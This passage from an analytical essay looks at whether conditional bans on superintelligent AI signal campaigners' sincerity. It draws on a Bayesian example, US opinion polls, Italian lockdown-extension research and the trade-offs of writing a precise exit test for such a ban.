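Ball, Marcus and Patel were judging whether a proposal was wise, not accusing the people proposing it of lying. A condition could make a ban more acceptable to such critics without giving a suspicious outsider any reason to think the campaigners meant it.

### When a condition is evidence of sincerity

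The phrase "until it is safe" is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that sincere campaigns are more likely to use it. Suppose that an outsider initially gives a campaign a probability *p* of being sincere. If a share *s* of sincere campaigns would publish a certain condition, and a share *i* of insincere ones would, then after seeing the condition the outsider should believe that the campaign is sincere with probability

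*sp* / (*sp* + *i*(1 − *p*)).

The numbers in this example are invented. The outsider starts with *p* at 0.5. A vague clause is easy for any campaign to adopt, so 90% of sincere campaigns and 85% of insincere ones use one. Seeing the clause raises the outsider's belief that the campaign is sincere from 50% to about 51%.

Now suppose that 50% of sincere campaigns publish a precise test and bind themselves to accept the result. The rest don't, because such a test is hard to write and may cause trouble later. Suppose also that only 5% of insincere campaigns make this commitment, because a developer might pass the test and they would have to let the ban end. Seeing a campaign make the commitment then raises the outsider's belief that it is sincere to about 91%.

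A more suspicious outsider, who started with a 10% estimate that the campaign was sincere, would move to only 10.5% after reading the vague clause but to about 53% after reading the precise test. On the same numbers, an outsider who started at 50% would drop to about 34% if the campaign published no precise test. That justifies some suspicion, but about a third of such campaigns would still be sincere. Most campaigns for an AI ban have not published a precise test.

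A precise test is convincing only if an insincere campaign would be afraid to publish it. A campaigner who is certain that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe risks nothing by promising to accept a proof. If 40% of insincere campaigns were willing to publish a precise but hopeless test, seeing one would raise the outsider's belief that the campaign is sincere from 50% to only about 56%. A demand for strict proof therefore adds little to a campaign's credibility, however precisely the campaign defines it.

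A campaign also can't easily bind itself. It can change the exit condition on its website whenever it likes, and it has no power to make a legislature lift a ban. It could write the exit condition into its draft law and give the decision to a judge it doesn't appoint. It could also promise publicly to support lifting the ban once that judge was satisfied. Breaking the promise would damage only its reputation, but a campaign depends heavily on its reputation.

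Campaigners can show sincerity in other ways. MIRI, for example, is willing to put off potential allies by saying that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. But even people who trusted the campaigners completely would not know whether anyone could pass the test or whether a government would then lift the ban.

Some opponents may never consider the condition. Mowshowitz, who declined to sign the 2023 letter, complains that people have for years used it as "a club" against anyone who worries about advanced AI, by claiming that everyone with such worries must have wanted that pause.

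### What the polls can tell us

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll is useful because it counted people who wanted a permanent ban separately from those who wanted a conditional one. Bryson Gillette ran the survey online and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents were asked how expert-level and superhuman AI should each be developed. Expert-level AI meant systems that could pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled professionals. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents also read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that its supporters expected "enormous benefits" and that critics warned of "extreme risks".

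| Position | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | 17% |
| Develop it only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable | 34% | 40% |
| In between | 16% | 22% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as quickly as possible | 16% | 17% |

People were much less willing to rule out expert-level AI permanently, and most of those who opposed building it now would accept it once it was safe.

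These figures suggest that between roughly 34% and 64% of people would support a conditional ban on superhuman AI. Support would be around 34% if everyone who answered "never" rejected a ban that might end, and around 64% if they all accepted it as the best available option. Another question in the same survey suggests that many of those who answered "never" would accept it. The Future of Life Institute reports that 64% of respondents, coincidentally the same figure, also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. If nobody who answered "never" had supported the pause, about nine in ten of the remaining respondents would have had to, including most of those who were happy for development to continue.

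However, people could support several approaches, and even more (73%) supported slow, heavily regulated development. A pause until safety is proven was one of the three most popular approaches among people who knew least about what AI can already do. Those who knew most preferred regulation like that of medicines, but were also more likely to oppose building superhuman AI under present conditions.

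AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June 2026 online survey of 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. One option was a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The exit condition was the same both times, yet support for the ban differed by 42 points because the alternative had changed.

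The same voters were much more supportive of a condition when they were not offered an alternative. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. This figure is not directly comparable, because the statement concerned more advanced systems and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Voters also preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a light-touch approach, by 68% to 20%, which is close to the ban's margin over no regulation. When the alternative was weak, voters seem to have supported a ban that lasts until AI is safe about as much as a review that AI has to pass.

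The institute nevertheless called its conditional option "an outright ban" in its charts. The Future of Life Institute's press release, by contrast, had made "never" answers sound conditional. Many people see only the summary of a poll or proposal, so they may never learn whether a ban was meant to end.

Voters preferred one conditional arrangement to the permanent alternatives. When asked who should regulate AI, 50% would let states do so until Congress passed federal legislation, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from regulating it at all. The conditional option may have been more popular because "until" sounds reasonable, or because people often choose the middle option.

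Other recent polls are less informative about permanence. Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*), but this group may include both people who want it never built and people who want it delayed. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so respondents could have been supporting either part. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will harm people by acting on their own. A campaign whose conditional ban sounds permanent could lose the support of some of these worried people.

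Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, now seems to think that a condition will help him in Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), he posted the slogan "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in November 2026. In an interview released soon afterwards, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would restrain RSI "until we have better control on the situation", and thought that some Republicans might support the bill. But the new bill would also be much narrower than the old one, which may attract Republicans more than the condition does. The condition itself, "better control", is at least as vague as anything in the 2025 Statement.

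All these polls measure support for a policy, not trust in the people who propose it. A researcher could measure how a condition affects trust by randomly assigning people to read about the same ban with no end, with a vague condition for ending it, or with a named test and an independent judge. Each group would then be asked how long they expected the ban to last and whether they believed the campaigners. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would require about 1,600 people in each group.

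### Lockdowns, trial periods and expiry dates

Research on COVID-19 lockdowns shows how people react when a temporary restriction lasts longer than they expected. *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures* (Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues, 2023) surveyed representative samples of Italians during the first wave of the pandemic, with 894 people in mid-March 2020, 891 in early April and 912 in late April. The government first announced that the lockdown would end on 3 April, then extended it to 13 April and again to 3 May.

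In each survey, people said whether they expected the lockdown to end on the official date, or to continue for a few weeks, a few months or indefinitely. They then said whether they would isolate themselves more, less or about the same if it were extended for a few weeks, for a few months, or indefinitely, for as long as the authorities thought necessary. The three extensions appeared in random order.

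Most people said they would carry on as before whatever happened. The share who planned to isolate less rose from 12.4% for an extension of a few weeks to 19.5% for an indefinite one. But surprise seemed to matter more than length. When an extension was longer than someone had expected, the odds of planning to cut back rather than carry on were about 1.5 times as high as when it matched their expectation, and about twice as high when it was much longer. Extensions shorter than expected had little effect. After accounting for surprise, Briscese and colleagues found no clear link between the length of the extension and plans to cut back.

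People who had believed the official end date reacted worst to an extension. In March fewer than 3% of Italians expected the lockdown to end on the announced day, so an extension would have surprised few of them. By late April nearly 40% expected it to end on schedule. Mobile phone data fit this pattern, showing that people stayed apart after the first extension but began to mix more after the second. Warmer weather and falling case numbers could also explain the change.

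The survey measured what people said they would do. Briscese and colleagues also couldn't control what people expected, so those who expected an early end may have differed in other ways, such as being less afraid of the virus. The results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for that fear, which they had measured in the first survey.

The study suggests that campaigners take a risk if they announce an end date they don't expect to keep. If governments had adopted the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter and then extended it repeatedly, people who expected it to last six months might have felt cheated, even though the letter's wording was "at least" six months. Briscese and colleagues advise governments to say from the start that a temporary measure might be extended, and ideally to name the criteria they will use. The advice is sensible, but the study didn't test it, because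 none of the three extensions came with specific criteria.

The results may not apply well to AI. A lockdown needs the daily cooperation of millions of people, whose lives it disrupts at once, whereas a ban on superintelligence would mainly need the cooperation of some companies and governments. Most people might hardly notice that a system had not been built. The Italian extensions also lasted weeks, while an AI ban might last decades. The results probably apply best to investors and governments that had planned for a restart and then saw it postponed, but even this is a guess, because Briscese and colleagues surveyed ordinary residents.

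A trial period can make people like a policy more. Before Stockholm tried charging drivers to enter the city in the first half of 2006, most residents opposed the charge. After seeing traffic fall, a narrow majority voted to keep it, and it became permanent the next year. A trial pause in AI would be less persuasive, because people would notice the delay to new products but couldn't see a catastrophe that had been avoided. The Stockholm trial might also alarm critics of a pause, because it led to a permanent policy.

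Expiry dates have a mixed record too. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed on schedule in 2004. In 2001 Congress gave the government new surveillance powers, many of them set to expire after about four years, and in 2006 it made most of those permanent. Someone who remembered only the surveillance law would have reason to distrust a promise that a restriction was temporary.

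### The costs of a precise condition

Sincere campaigns have several reasons to hesitate before publishing a precise test, even if it would be much more convincing than a vague clause.

Developers may learn to pass the test without making their systems safe. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the systems developers submit is safe, and that a test passes 90% of the safe ones and 5% of the others. Two-thirds of the systems that pass will then be safe. If developers adjust their systems to the test until 40% of the unsafe ones pass, only a fifth of those that pass will be safe. A regulator could keep part of the test secret and change it often. But companies would then know less about what they had to do, and critics would have more reason to fear that the regulator would never be satisfied.

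Marcus raised a related problem with the Sanders-Casar bill. He thought it was naive about how complicated it is to measure what an AI can do, and that it would leave room for authoritarians "to play games with the rules".

A test can also go out of date. Campaigners who agreed to a test in 2026 might discover in 2030 that it missed the main danger. If the law entitled any developer who passed the test to proceed, a regulator might have to approve a system it believed was unsafe. Some limits on what a ban would cover have already gone out of date in a similar way. PauseAI set one of its limits at models likely to exceed GPT-4, and ordinary commercial products passed GPT-4 long ago.

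The Sanders-Casar bill shows how a detailed list can cover more than its sponsors may have intended. According to Reason, the bill would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason argues that, by this description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. The list is also imprecise. The bill defines a precursor as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and people could argue for years about how much acceleration counts as "greatly".

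A campaign that corrected a mistake in its test could look like it was acting in bad faith, because outsiders cannot easily distinguish a campaigner who makes the test harder in response to new evidence from one who never wanted anybody to pass it. The campaign could reduce this problem by saying in advance what kind of discovery would justify a change, and by letting an independent judge decide whether such a discovery had been made. PauseAI expects politicians to alter whatever it proposes, and it responds by trying to be "consistent and clear" about what it wants, but consistently repeating a particular test will make that test more awkward to change.

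PauseAI also uses its exit condition to answer the objection that a pause would give less careful companies time to catch up with the current leaders. It replies that catching up would matter if the pause ended on a fixed date, but that a pause lasting until people can prove AI safe should not end with anyone building unsafe systems. The objection would apply again if politicians loosened the exit condition.

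A precise test could also drive away supporters who never want the ban to end. The signatories quoted in Hardin's press release disagree about this. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, wants researchers to work out how to design AI that cannot harm people, "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader, calls creating superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous. Both could sign a sentence about scientific consensus and public buy-in, but Moore would have much less reason to sign a document explaining exactly how a company could get permission to build superintelligence. If half of the Americans who answered "never" in the 2025 poll abandoned a campaign for this reason, its potential support would fall from 64% to 49%.

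Some supporters of the Statement therefore defend its vagueness. Scott Alexander argued that people can first make it widely known that they share a concern and work out specific plans later. Nate Soares of MIRI would have written a different text but signed this one anyway. Kokotajlo signed because he considered it common sense, though he acknowledged that it was not a detailed policy and that much work remained.
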